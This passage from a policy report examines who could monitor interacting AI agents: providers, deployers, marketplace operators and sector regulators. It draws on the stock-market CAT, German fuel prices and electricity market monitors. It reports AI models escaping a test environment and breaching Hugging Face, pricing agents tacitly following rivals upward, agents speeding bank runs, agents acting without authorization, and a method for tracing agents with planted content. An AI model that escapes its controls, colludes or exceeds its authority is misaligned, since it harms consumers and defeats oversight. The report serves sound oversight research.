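| Operator | FINRA CAT, under contract to the SROs | The SEC or its designee |
| Who decides what to collect | The SEC, often on proposals from the SROs | The SEC |
| Who approves the budget | The SROs' operating committee | Congress |
| Who pays first | SROs one third, brokers two thirds | The SEC, from its appropriation |

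Randall also reports savings of more than $100 million a year. The budget had already fallen by about that much between the first 2025 version and March 2026, so the figure may mostly reflect cuts already made.

Groups that had fought over the CAT for years mostly agree on how to fund it. According to Legis1, SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel and the exchange companies Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX all supported paying for it by appropriation when the SEC asked in April. SIFMA (2026) has since endorsed the November proposal, and the American Securities Association welcomed it. The Cato Institute would rather eliminate the CAT than change its owner.

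The exchanges worry mainly about access to the data, which they need to police their own markets. Nasdaq and Cboe want every self-regulatory organization to have equal access. The SEC has asked whether exchanges, most of which are for-profit companies, should use a publicly funded system for free or pay for a license. SIFMA suggests keeping FINRA CAT as the operator, which would avoid a second change of contractor.

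If Congress funded the CAT through an appropriation, it would have to approve the amount, but investors would probably still pay. Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act requires the SEC to collect transaction fees designed to recover its appropriation. The SEC charges the SROs, which charge their members, which charge their customers.

Having to fund the database from the SEC's appropriation is the discipline SIFMA wants, but it is also the main risk. A $147 million budget for the database would equal about 7% of the agency's fiscal 2025 appropriation of roughly $2.1 billion. If Congress provided less than the SEC requested, the agency would have to choose between funding the database and funding its examiners and lawyers. Cuts to the database might seem harmless until investigators needed the missing records after the next crash.

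Some members of Congress also oppose the CAT, or at least its fees. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supported the lawsuit against the 2026 funding order. Brokers' reports arrive every trading day, but appropriations sometimes lapse, as they did during the 43-day federal shutdown in the fall of 2025.

If the transition ends in December 2027, it will finish only three months before broker fees stop. A delay of more than three months could leave the SROs paying for everything, unless the SEC extends the fees.

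### Choices for a record of AI agents

Joint industry ownership would probably work worse for agents than it did for stocks. The exchanges and FINRA already had legal duties, power over their members and a supervisor when the SEC gave them the job. AI providers and deployers have no comparable body. A company owned by several providers could not compel deployers to report, and it would hold evidence about its owners' products. If a public authority is going to rely on the record, a public owner seems the better default. A marketplace could still keep its own log and hand over records when the law requires it.

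If a legislature chose industry ownership anyway, it should at least count companies under common control as one voter. The operating committee for US consolidated stock-price data does this, and it gives a second vote to any group whose market share exceeds 15%.

The public owner can hire a specialist to operate the record, as the SROs did, but should expect to replace that contractor at some point. The owner should therefore hold the rights to the data formats and the software that links records. It should also avoid paying the contractor per record, because that would reward collecting more.

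**Payment.** Suppose the shared record for the twelve retailers on the marketplace costs $120,000 a year. Retailer A makes a tenth of the sales, but its pricing agent produces half the records. A would pay $12,000 if the fee were based on sales and $60,000 if it were based on records. The fee based on records gives A a reason to make its agent less active, but also a reason to leave records out, so the marketplace operator should count the records. If the retailers sold only through their own websites, nobody could check A's count, and a fee based on sales would be safer.

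Agents could make this mismatch much worse than it is in stock trading. When Anthropic's test agents flooded a queue, the system accepted almost none of their requests, so a fee on accepted requests only would have had to cover the cost of recording all the others.

Someone needs both the power and a reason to refuse new data. The simplest way to arrange this is to make the authority that wants a data field pay to store it. The SEC's proposal comes close, since the agency would set the requirements and ask Congress for the money. But competition, banking and consumer authorities might all use one record of agent interactions. If only the record's owner paid, the others could keep asking for more at its expense, much as the SEC could with the CAT. Each authority should pay according to the fields it requests and the searches it runs, and firms should be able to object when a new field would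 cost them more than it is worth.

The law should also specify which details to drop if volumes exceed the forecast. For example, repeated offers that nobody accepted might be summarized first, while payments are kept in full. Multi-year funding or a reserve would help keep the record running through a lapse in appropriations. Citadel has complained about how CAT LLC built up and used its reserve, so the rules should cap the size of any reserve and list its permitted uses.

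**Early signs of trouble.** The CAT's experience suggests several things to check each quarter, well before the annual budget:

- Daily records are far above the forecast, even if the cost of each one is falling.
- Most of the growth comes from one kind of record that investigators seldom use.
- Late or faulty reports are causing a lot of reprocessing, and the firms responsible pay nothing extra.
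- The owner and the firms still have no settled funding formula after reporting has begun.
- Old reporting systems are still running. FINRA retired its old audit trail for brokers' orders in 2021, but brokers still answer "blue sheet" requests that overlap with the CAT.

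## AI providers and deployers as the watchers

A public record of agent interactions would need a statute, a budget and probably several years to build, but the companies that supply, run and host agents already hold much of the information. Platform operators can observe interactions best, though only on their own platforms. A provider can examine each agent more closely, but it covers far fewer interactions than its market share suggests, and a deployer knows only its own side of an interaction.

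### What providers can see

Each time an agent decides what to do next, its software sends the model a request containing the agent's instructions, the results of earlier steps and any outside information it has collected. A provider that hosts the model receives these requests and can link them to a customer's account. Provider X might therefore know the wholesale costs of the seven retailers that use its model, which the marketplace doesn't know.

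X could also run an experiment that outside observers could not. Suppose Retailer C's agent raised its price just after a rival did. X could take the request the agent sent before raising the price and rerun it several times with the rival's old price. If the model then didn't raise C's price, the rival's increase had probably caused C's. Timestamps and event numbers can't establish causation. X would need C's permission, or a legal duty, to use the data this way.

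Providers already compare activity across accounts to catch misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps and used the company's model, Claude, to play many of the matches. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented people talked with at least 25,000 users. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it, so recognizing the scheme required comparing conversations and accounts.

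The same report covers illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its own model on a rival's answers. The largest campaign sent up to 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic attributed it to Alibaba. Providers sometimes also see things that a platform would miss. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that ran fabricated personas on several social networks and asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which the social networks could not see.

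These cases show that providers can link accounts, but in each case the accounts served one operation that was breaking the rules. The twelve retailers are separate firms with legitimate accounts, and each agent's behavior looks normal. None of these reports shows that a provider has found a harmful pattern among such customers. The companies also describe only what they caught, so nobody can tell how much they missed.

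Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Srikumar and Nguyen note that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one real-time safety check from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on traffic that looked risky. But a light check would not flag a retailer raising a kettle's price by 0.8%, so X would have to choose markets to study and compare accounts over days or weeks.

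### What providers cannot see

A provider can see what an agent asks the model, but often not how the agent's actions affect others. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had seen tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in its own test. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. This incident should have been easier to trace than most because OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer.

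Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two views:

1. An authorized body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive piece of content where the agent will read it.
2. It notes when the agent reads the content.
3. It asks the provider to search its logs for that content within a short period.
4. A match identifies the customer account behind the agent.

The content can be as simple as an unusual reference code in a message. In tests on agents whose operators weren't trying to hide, such codes identified the right session almost every time. For operators who filter out odd strings, the method uses combinations of topic, tone or layout that the agent needs to do its task. It finds the owner of one agent at a time, so it would help someone who already suspected a particular seller but would not reveal that twelve sellers were acting together.

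The search also works only if the provider kept a log. Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. They may have good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't later compare three weeks of requests. Anthropic lists abuse of zero retention among the ways state-linked researchers evaded its controls. A monitoring mandate could let providers delete the text but require them to keep the account, time and event number.

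Firms can avoid provider monitoring by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers. Even when a provider hosts the model, an intermediary may hide the customer. Anthropic reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model. A deployer in that position would unknowingly record the wrong model, and Anthropic could not identify the deployer from the account name.

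### How many interactions a provider covers

A provider with 40% of the market sees both sides of far less than 40% of interactions. Suppose provider *i* runs a share *s*<sub>*i*</sub> of all agents, and agents meet at random. The chance that one agent in a pair uses that provider is *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the chance that both do is *s*<sub>*i*</sub> × *s*<sub>*i*</sub>. Adding these squares across all providers gives the share of pairs in which both agents use the same provider:

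covered share = Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub>²

For a market with four providers, the results are:

| Provider's share of agents | Sees both sides | Sees one side | Sees neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 30% | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |

The "both sides" column adds up to 30%, so even if all four providers monitored their traffic perfectly, the other 70% of pairs would be split between two providers that each saw only one side.

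In a small group, counting the pairs is more exact than using the formula, which allows an agent to be paired with itself. Of the retailers' 66 pairs, 21 are among provider X's seven agents and 10 are among provider Y's five, so the covered share is 47%. The formula would give 51%. The other 35 pairs, or 53%, have one agent on each provider's model, so neither provider sees both sides.

Coverage falls further when a task passes through several firms. A provider with 40% of agents would see every agent in only 6.4% of three-agent chains and about 1% of five-agent chains.

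Real agents don't meet at random, so a provider may see more or less than the formula suggests. If most firms in an industry use one provider, that provider sees more. Agents on the same model may also be the most likely to move together, so X's 21 pairs could contain a large part of the problem. But one firm may use several models for different steps, in which case a provider may not see everything that even one side does. The dating-app studio used other companies' models to suggest replies and generate images. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the bad actors it disrupted were increasingly using more than one model.

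Seeing one side is still useful. X's customers' agents read the prices of Y's five retailers before reacting to them, so X would know what those retailers charged but not why they had changed their prices.

Pooling would close much of the gap. The providers with 40% and 30% of agents cover 25% of pairs separately and would cover 49% together.

### Conflicts of interest and antitrust

If X monitored its customers, it would be looking for harm that its own model might be causing. If it found that its agents tend to follow one another's price increases, it would create evidence for lawsuits against itself and the retailers. Some retailers might move to Y if Y monitored them less closely. Retailers could also reasonably object to X studying their costs and strategies, especially if X sold its own pricing service.

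If X told all seven retailers that their agents were following one another, and each knew that the others had received the same message, X might become the go-between for a price-fixing arrangement. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. X would be safer changing the model's behavior or reporting the pattern to an authority.

To see the 35 mixed pairs, X and Y would have to share data. AI companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceX's AI business or smaller developers. The forum's *Progress Update* lists three subjects for this sharing: weaknesses in models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It does not mention interactions among customers' agents.

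Antitrust law makes even this limited sharing difficult. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect distillation. But the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify it, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony and calls antitrust fear a central obstacle, but acknowledges that commercial and personal rivalries may also contribute. Companies can still connect some cases by publishing their findings. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI recognized a group in an Anthropic threat report as one it had already disrupted, though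 by then each company had investigated the group separately.

A legal safe harbor could help, and there is a precedent in cybersecurity. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, and Congress enacted similar protection in 2015. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would protect exchanges about six kinds of AI security risk. A company relying on it would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address one of those risks.

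The bill could cover some harms from interacting agents, such as agents that together disrupt critical infrastructure or escape their operators' control. It would not help with the twelve retailers, because its safe harbor excludes "exchanges of price or cost information." The exclusion makes sense, since rivals can use such exchanges to keep prices high, but the same information is needed to detect pricing agents following one another.

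The bill's prospects are unclear. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would be useful. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging." But the experts and the administration were discussing agreements to slow AI development, which restrict competition much more directly than sharing evidence of harm does.

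For pricing data, it is probably better to keep competitors from seeing one another's records. A statute could require X and Y each to report to a public authority, and technical methods might let an analyst compare records without exposing their full contents. This would remove most of the antitrust risk, but the providers would then supply the data while someone else did the monitoring.

### What deployers can see

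A deployer usually has the fullest record of its own agent, including its instructions, tools, costs and any human approvals. It can also change the agent's instructions or switch it off without asking anyone else.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 26* would require the deployer of a high-risk AI system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create certain serious risks, it would have to inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

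These duties cover few of the agents discussed here because they apply only to high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary retail pricing. The EU has also postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Incident reporting would not cover the remaining agents either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, so an 18% rise in kettle prices would not appear to qualify.

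Six months is also a short time to keep logs for an investigation across firms. If an authority noticed the retailers' price rise two months late and then took five months to reconstruct it, about as long as it took to reconstruct the 2010 crash, the earliest log entries could already be gone.

The Act's reliance on the provider's instructions may still be useful, because a provider could tell deployers to check whether their pricing agents follow rivals' increases more readily than their cuts. But the same approach could shift work to firms that cannot do it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have sometimes passed responsibility for managing risk to users who lacked practical control. A retailer can check how its own agent reacts to rivals, but not whether eleven other agents react the same way.

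People outside the company often notice failures that its monitoring systems miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. But people can report a failure only when they can tell that something has gone wrong. A shopper who pays $47.20 for a kettle that cost $40 three weeks earlier may complain about the price but has no particular reason to suspect the retailer's AI agent.

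### How liability affects what firms record

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when one agent passes work to another. Suppose a retailer's agent asks a delivery firm's agent to import some kettles, and the delivery firm's agent asks a customs broker's agent to complete the forms. Customs officials hold the shipment because the forms contain an error. The retailer's log may show only that its agent requested a delivery and that the delivery failed.

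Srinivasan, writing as a master of laws student, explains why existing liability rules fit such chains poorly. Product liability law has rules for parts made by different companies, but they assume that someone chose the parts in advance. Here, the delivery firm's agent chose the broker's agent while doing the job. An employer can be liable for what its employees do with its authority, but the retailer never authorized the broker's agent and may not know it took part. A court could divide responsibility among the three firms, but only with a record of every handoff to show what each had contributed.

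AB 316, a California law that took effect in January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not settle how several companies should share the blame.

This gives firms a reason to keep sparse records. If the delivery firm logs every handoff and the customs broker logs almost nothing, an injured customer can more easily build a case against the delivery firm. Its lawyers might sensibly advise it to record less and not volunteer what it knows. Contracts could require better records, but only between firms that know about each other.

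A mandate could reverse this incentive. Srinivasan suggests requiring a log entry at each handoff that shows which agent acted, what it received, what it produced and who built it. She also suggests that the law might presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless that developer can show otherwise. The developer would then want good records from every firm further down the chain, but it could have to pay for other firms' mistakes when their records were missing. A court could instead presume that missing records were unfavorable to the firm that was required to keep them, so that firm would bear the cost.

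Deployers could also pool their records, but for the retailers this would be even riskier than pooling among providers. Twelve direct competitors would be exchanging their costs, sales and pricing instructions, which is roughly what they would do if they wanted to fix prices. A neutral third party could hold the records and tell each retailer only about its own agent, but retailers with something to hide could still stay out.

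### What platform operators can see

A marketplace operator can see both sides of every interaction on its platform, regardless of which models the agents use. It records the time of every price change on the same clock, so it can work out which agents influence which others.

Suppose each of the twelve agents changes its kettle price 40 times a day, at random moments. Over three weeks, Retailer A makes 840 changes. The chance that B changes its price in the two seconds after any given one is about 0.09%, so the operator should expect this less than once in the three weeks. If B followed A within two seconds 300 times, coincidence would not explain it. Repeating the calculation for all 132 combinations of leader and follower would show which agents respond to which.

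Two agents might still change prices at about the same time because both were responding to something else, such as a supplier's announcement. The operator could test this by delaying A's new prices in B's data feed by ten minutes on randomly chosen days. If B's changes also came ten minutes later on those days, B was responding to A. The test would fail if B's agent read prices from the marketplace's public pages instead.

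Operators of code repositories and tool registries could also record which agent opened a file before submitting its own work, and so trace a bad shortcut from one firm's agent to another's. Vaid needed this kind of map to see cheating spread through a network of agents.

The marketplace operator sees only what happens on its own platform. If Retailer A raises its price on its own website first and the other agents copy the increase from there, the operator may see eleven sellers raise their prices with no obvious leader.

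Higher prices can also benefit the marketplace operator. With a 10% commission, it earns $4.00 on a $40 kettle and $4.72 after an 18% price increase. Its total commission rises unless unit sales fall by more than about 15%. The operator may still want low prices to attract shoppers, so its interests will not always conflict with theirs. But if it sells kettles itself or offers sellers its own pricing agent, it has another reason not to watch closely.

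A mandate for platform operators should therefore specify what they must look for and when they must report it. It should also let an outside authority rerun the analysis on the original records. Otherwise, an operator could comply by searching only for patterns it does not expect to find.

### Who could have caught the retailers' price rise

In the original example, where the retailers share one marketplace, each company could have seen part of what was happening:

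| Company | What it could have seen | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| One retailer | Its own costs and its agent's activity, plus rivals' public prices | Tell its agent not to follow increases, or switch it off |
| Provider X | Requests from seven agents, including both sides of 21 pairs | Rerun requests with different rival prices, change its model, report the pattern |
| Provider Y | Requests from five agents, including both sides of 10 pairs | The same for its own customers |
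| Marketplace operator | All twelve price histories and both sides of all 66 pairs | Map who follows whom, limit how often sellers change prices, require them to disclose their models |

The marketplace could have acted first. After one week, the $40 kettle would have cost about $42.27, and the marketplace would already have had hundreds of price changes from each seller to analyze. It could have found that the agents were following one another's prices, but not whether wholesale costs had also risen. It could have asked the sellers for recent invoices to check that.

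Provider X might have been able to answer the cost question for its seven customers straight away, because some of them probably gave their agents cost data. But X would have had no particular reason to examine kettle prices unless the marketplace or an authority alerted it, and the marketplace might not have known which provider to ask.

If the retailers had sold only through their own websites, X would have had the widest view of the agents themselves, but it would have missed one or both agents in 45 of the 66 pairs.

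## Sector regulators as the watchers

Sector regulators can already order many firms to hand over records, which avoids the antitrust risk of competitors pooling them. They also have staff and, in some industries, years of data on how firms behaved before adopting AI agents.

Regulators can demand information from firms they don't suspect of wrongdoing. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, can order companies to explain how a market works. In July 2024 it ordered eight companies to describe services that use personal data to set individual prices. The largest US banks report their liquidity (roughly, the cash they can raise and the withdrawals they expect) to the Federal Reserve every business day. Regulators can also impose large fines, such as the European Commission's fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for price fixing.

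Sector regulators also know what normal behavior looks like. A bank supervisor expects deposits to fall around tax deadlines and recover around paydays. If customers' agents moved 2% of deposits out of a bank on April 15, the supervisor might not be concerned, but would probably call the bank about the same outflow on an ordinary Tuesday in June.

### Finance

Financial supervisors have thought more than most about how agents might interact. In June, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents began trading and responded alike to the same trigger, they could make a sell-off worse. Supervisors therefore need to ask both whether each firm uses its models well and whether the financial system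 can "observe and contain their resulting behaviours."

Breeden doubted that a human could realistically approve everything an agent does, and suggested that agents' objectives might include public policy goals. Central banks might also use AI to simulate how financial firms interact. These ideas are under study. A British parliamentary committee said in a January report that the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" exposed the public to potentially serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

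Financial supervisors already have some of the data they need to observe trading agents. British and EU rules require investment firms to report each transaction by the end of the next working day and to identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. But each firm assigns its own codes to its algorithms, so a supervisor could not tell from the reports that two firms' agents run on the same AI model. Adding a field for the model and its version would let supervisors identify these agents.

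The Bank of England is also studying what makes agents herd, working with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market with two kinds of asset manager, one that follows fixed rules and one that runs on a large language model. Researchers will compare how the two allocate their portfolios under controlled conditions. They want to know how the language-model managers interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to the project summary, they will also test how the agents behave under stress and try ways to change that behavior.

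The rule-based managers give the researchers a baseline. Suppose there are ten of them, and the first sells a bond after it has fallen 2%, the second after 4%, and so on up to 20%. A 5% fall makes two of them sell. If eight of ten language-model managers sell after the same fall, the extra selling comes from how they make decisions, since both groups saw the same price.

In June the BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results. Even a clear result would only show what agents do in a simulated market. Supervisors would still need records from real firms to find out whether those firms' agents behave the same way.

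Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr gave a more specific warning on November 16 that legitimate agents acting for bank customers could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards (Coglianese, 2026, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), an agent might detect that another bank pays more interest, or that its customer's bank is showing signs of strain, and move the money automatically. now Finance's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) reports that Barr thought agents could compress a run into minutes.

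Bank runs are already fast, and agents could make them faster. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits and can raise $1.5 billion in cash at short notice. If worried customers withdraw 5% of deposits a day, or $500 million, the bank has three days to find more cash. If instead customers with agents hold 30% of the deposits, and all their agents respond to the same rumor by withdrawing everything, the bank faces $3 billion in withdrawals at once. That is twice the cash it can raise, even though each agent is doing what its owner wants.

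A supervisor relying on daily reports would learn about such a run after the money had gone. But central banks often operate payment systems, so they can see some transfers between banks as they happen. If payment messages showed which transfers agents had started, a central bank could tell whether agents were driving an outflow. More usefully, supervisors could ask banks in advance how many customers use agents and what those agents respond to.

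This kind of run is still hypothetical. Experts interviewed for *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) pointed to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Deposit insurance also removes much of the reason to flee a weak bank, though it wouldn't stop an agent from chasing a higher interest rate. In the Fed's latest survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, but Coglianese lists their worries as cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing and a possible slowdown in AI earnings, which have little to do with interacting agents.

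Barr said that major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without authorization that the bank could verify. The proposed safeguards include explicit consent for particular actions and technical limits on what an agent can do. A bank that can't tell whose agent is in an account has little chance of explaining what thousands of agents are doing together, so banks probably need reliable agent identifiers before anyone can monitor how agents interact.

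*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that the Fed and two other top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI. They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defense and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Earlier in the year, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that routine US bank examinations had begun to cover AI governance, outside suppliers and kill switches.

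These are mostly questions about one bank at a time. A bank could answer all of them well and still run an agent that sells at the same moment as everyone else's. To detect this, supervisors would have to ask every bank the same questions and compare the answers. For each agent, they could ask which model it runs on, what makes it act and which outside agents it deals with. If 14 of 20 banks said their agents sell the same kind of bond on the same signal, supervisors would learn of an overlap that none of the 14 could know about. The Fed already reviews many banks side by side on other subjects.

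US supervisors may be slow to do this for agents. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that they were gathering information and relying on existing frameworks instead of writing AI rules. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, says the federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach. British regulators got involved earlier in at least one respect. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling worked with the Financial Conduct Authority while preparing trials of agents for retail customers.

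Supervisors also depend on what banks can tell them. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes a survey of 230 US bankers by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. Asked where their bank was least prepared, 34% chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline overstates this result, because a bank may have a kill switch or a reporting process even if that is where it is least prepared. Still, if more than a third of bankers think reporting AI failures is their bank's weakest area, a mandate that relies on banks' own reports will miss some failures.

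### Fuel prices in Germany

Competition authorities face the retailers' problem more directly. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms began reacting to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. Researchers could study this because Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had been collecting every station's prices for years.

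The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, was studying fuel prices before pricing algorithms were common. Its inquiry, published in 2011, found that Aral or Shell usually started a round of price increases and that the other typically followed three hours later. It also found that five companies could keep prices high together without an agreement. Germany then created a Market Transparency Unit for Fuels within the authority, and the unit began work in 2013.

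About 15,000 stations must report each change in the price of diesel and the two main kinds of gasoline within five minutes. The unit passes the prices to consumer apps so drivers can find the cheapest station nearby. The authority also keeps a record covering all the competing companies, but it does not receive each station's costs or learn what software set the price.

In a 2020 working paper, the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used these price data to study pricing algorithms that became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used the algorithms, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. If at least two of these measures changed abruptly at around the same time, they counted the station as an adopter.

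Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt the software when its local market was changing anyway. The economists therefore looked at whether each station's brand was adopting the software elsewhere. If it was, headquarters was probably encouraging adoption, which made the station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

Adopters' profit margins rose by about 9% on average, but a station with no nearby competitor gained nothing. The clearest evidence came from areas with exactly two competing stations:

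| Stations using the software | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | Baseline |
| One of the two | No change |
| Both | Up 28% |

If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, isolated stations should have gained too. The timing also suggests that the algorithms weakened competition. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted, which is consistent with algorithms gradually learning not to undercut each other. The economists never saw the software, so they inferred this from prices. But in the version they published in 2024, they also found that margins rose only where competing stations had all adopted.

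Drivers would have struggled to notice the change, because a 28% increase in a margin of 8 cents a liter adds a little over 2 cents to the price. Detecting the effect took several years of prices from thousands of stations.

A public feed can also cause some of the harm it helps to reveal, because competitors can read it as easily as drivers can. The economist Fernando Luco found that margins rose by about 10% after Chile required fuel stations to post their prices online, with the largest increases where drivers searched least. AI agents can read every price as soon as it appears, so an authority might do better to collect their prices immediately but publish them later.

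### When nobody has agreed to anything

Even a complete record of the retailers' prices might not show that anyone broke the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices," in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal deal. Both laws allow a company to watch its rivals' prices and decide by itself how to respond.

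The US Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel behavior alone does not prove a conspiracy. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the EU's highest court said that parallel prices prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. Investigators therefore look for further evidence, such as messages between competitors. The twelve retailers have sent no such messages, and each told its agent to obey the marketplace's rules.

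Lawyers could look for an intermediary linking the competitors. When the US Justice Department sued the rent-setting software company RealPage in 2024, it alleged that competing landlords had given RealPage private data, which the software used to recommend rents. Seven of the retailers use provider X's model, but their agents respond to public prices, and X also supplies many firms outside the kettle business. A shared model is therefore much weaker evidence than shared private data.

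The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could hardly order a business to ignore its rivals' prices when setting its own. This argument is weaker for software, because an authority can rerun an algorithm's decisions but not a human manager's. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms with certain properties, which authorities could test for by feeding an algorithm invented prices. For example, an authority could show Retailer C's agent a rival's price cut and see whether the agent responded with a much deeper cut to punish the rival.

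The provider might have withdrawn the agent's model by the time of the test, so an authority that expects to use such tests should be able to order providers to preserve old versions.

Some countries allow authorities to act without finding an offense. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a market that isn't working well and impose remedies even if every firm has obeyed the law. Germany gave the Bundeskartellamt a similar power in 2023. One possible remedy is to limit how often prices can rise, as Austria has done for fuel since before AI pricing agents existed. If kettle sellers could raise prices only once a day, their agents couldn't follow one another upward within seconds, although they could still do so from one day to the next.

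### Electricity market monitors

US wholesale electricity markets offer another model. In most of the country's organized power markets, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) requires a market monitor, a team of analysts with access to power plants' confidential offers. The monitor publishes reports on how well the market is working and recommends rule changes. It refers suspected violations to FERC, which can investigate and impose penalties.

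The monitors can estimate what a plant's electricity should cost, which gives them an advantage over a fuel authority that sees only prices. Suppose a gas plant burns 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas to produce a megawatt-hour, and gas costs $4 per million Btu. The fuel then costs $28 per megawatt-hour. If the plant offers the electricity at $90, the monitor has a good reason to ask why.

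Some market operators also act on high offers without proof of wrongdoing, such as an agreement among suppliers. PJM, which runs the power market for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, checks whether it could meet demand in a congested area without a given supplier and the two largest others. If it couldn't, it caps that supplier's offer at a level based on cost.

A monitor's independence isn't guaranteed. In 2007 PJM's monitor, then an employee, complained that managers had interfered with the work. PJM later moved the monitoring to a separate company. Referrals from monitors can lead to penalties. In 2013 a JPMorgan subsidiary paid $410 million to settle allegations of manipulative bidding after monitors in California and the Midwest referred its conduct to FERC.

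An online marketplace could host a similar monitor, with access to sellers' prices, costs and agent logs and a duty to report to a competition authority. The monitor would know the market better than a distant regulator and would gain less than the marketplace from higher commissions. But retailers selling on their own websites have no equivalent of an electricity market's operator, which handles every offer.

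### Where regulators' responsibilities end

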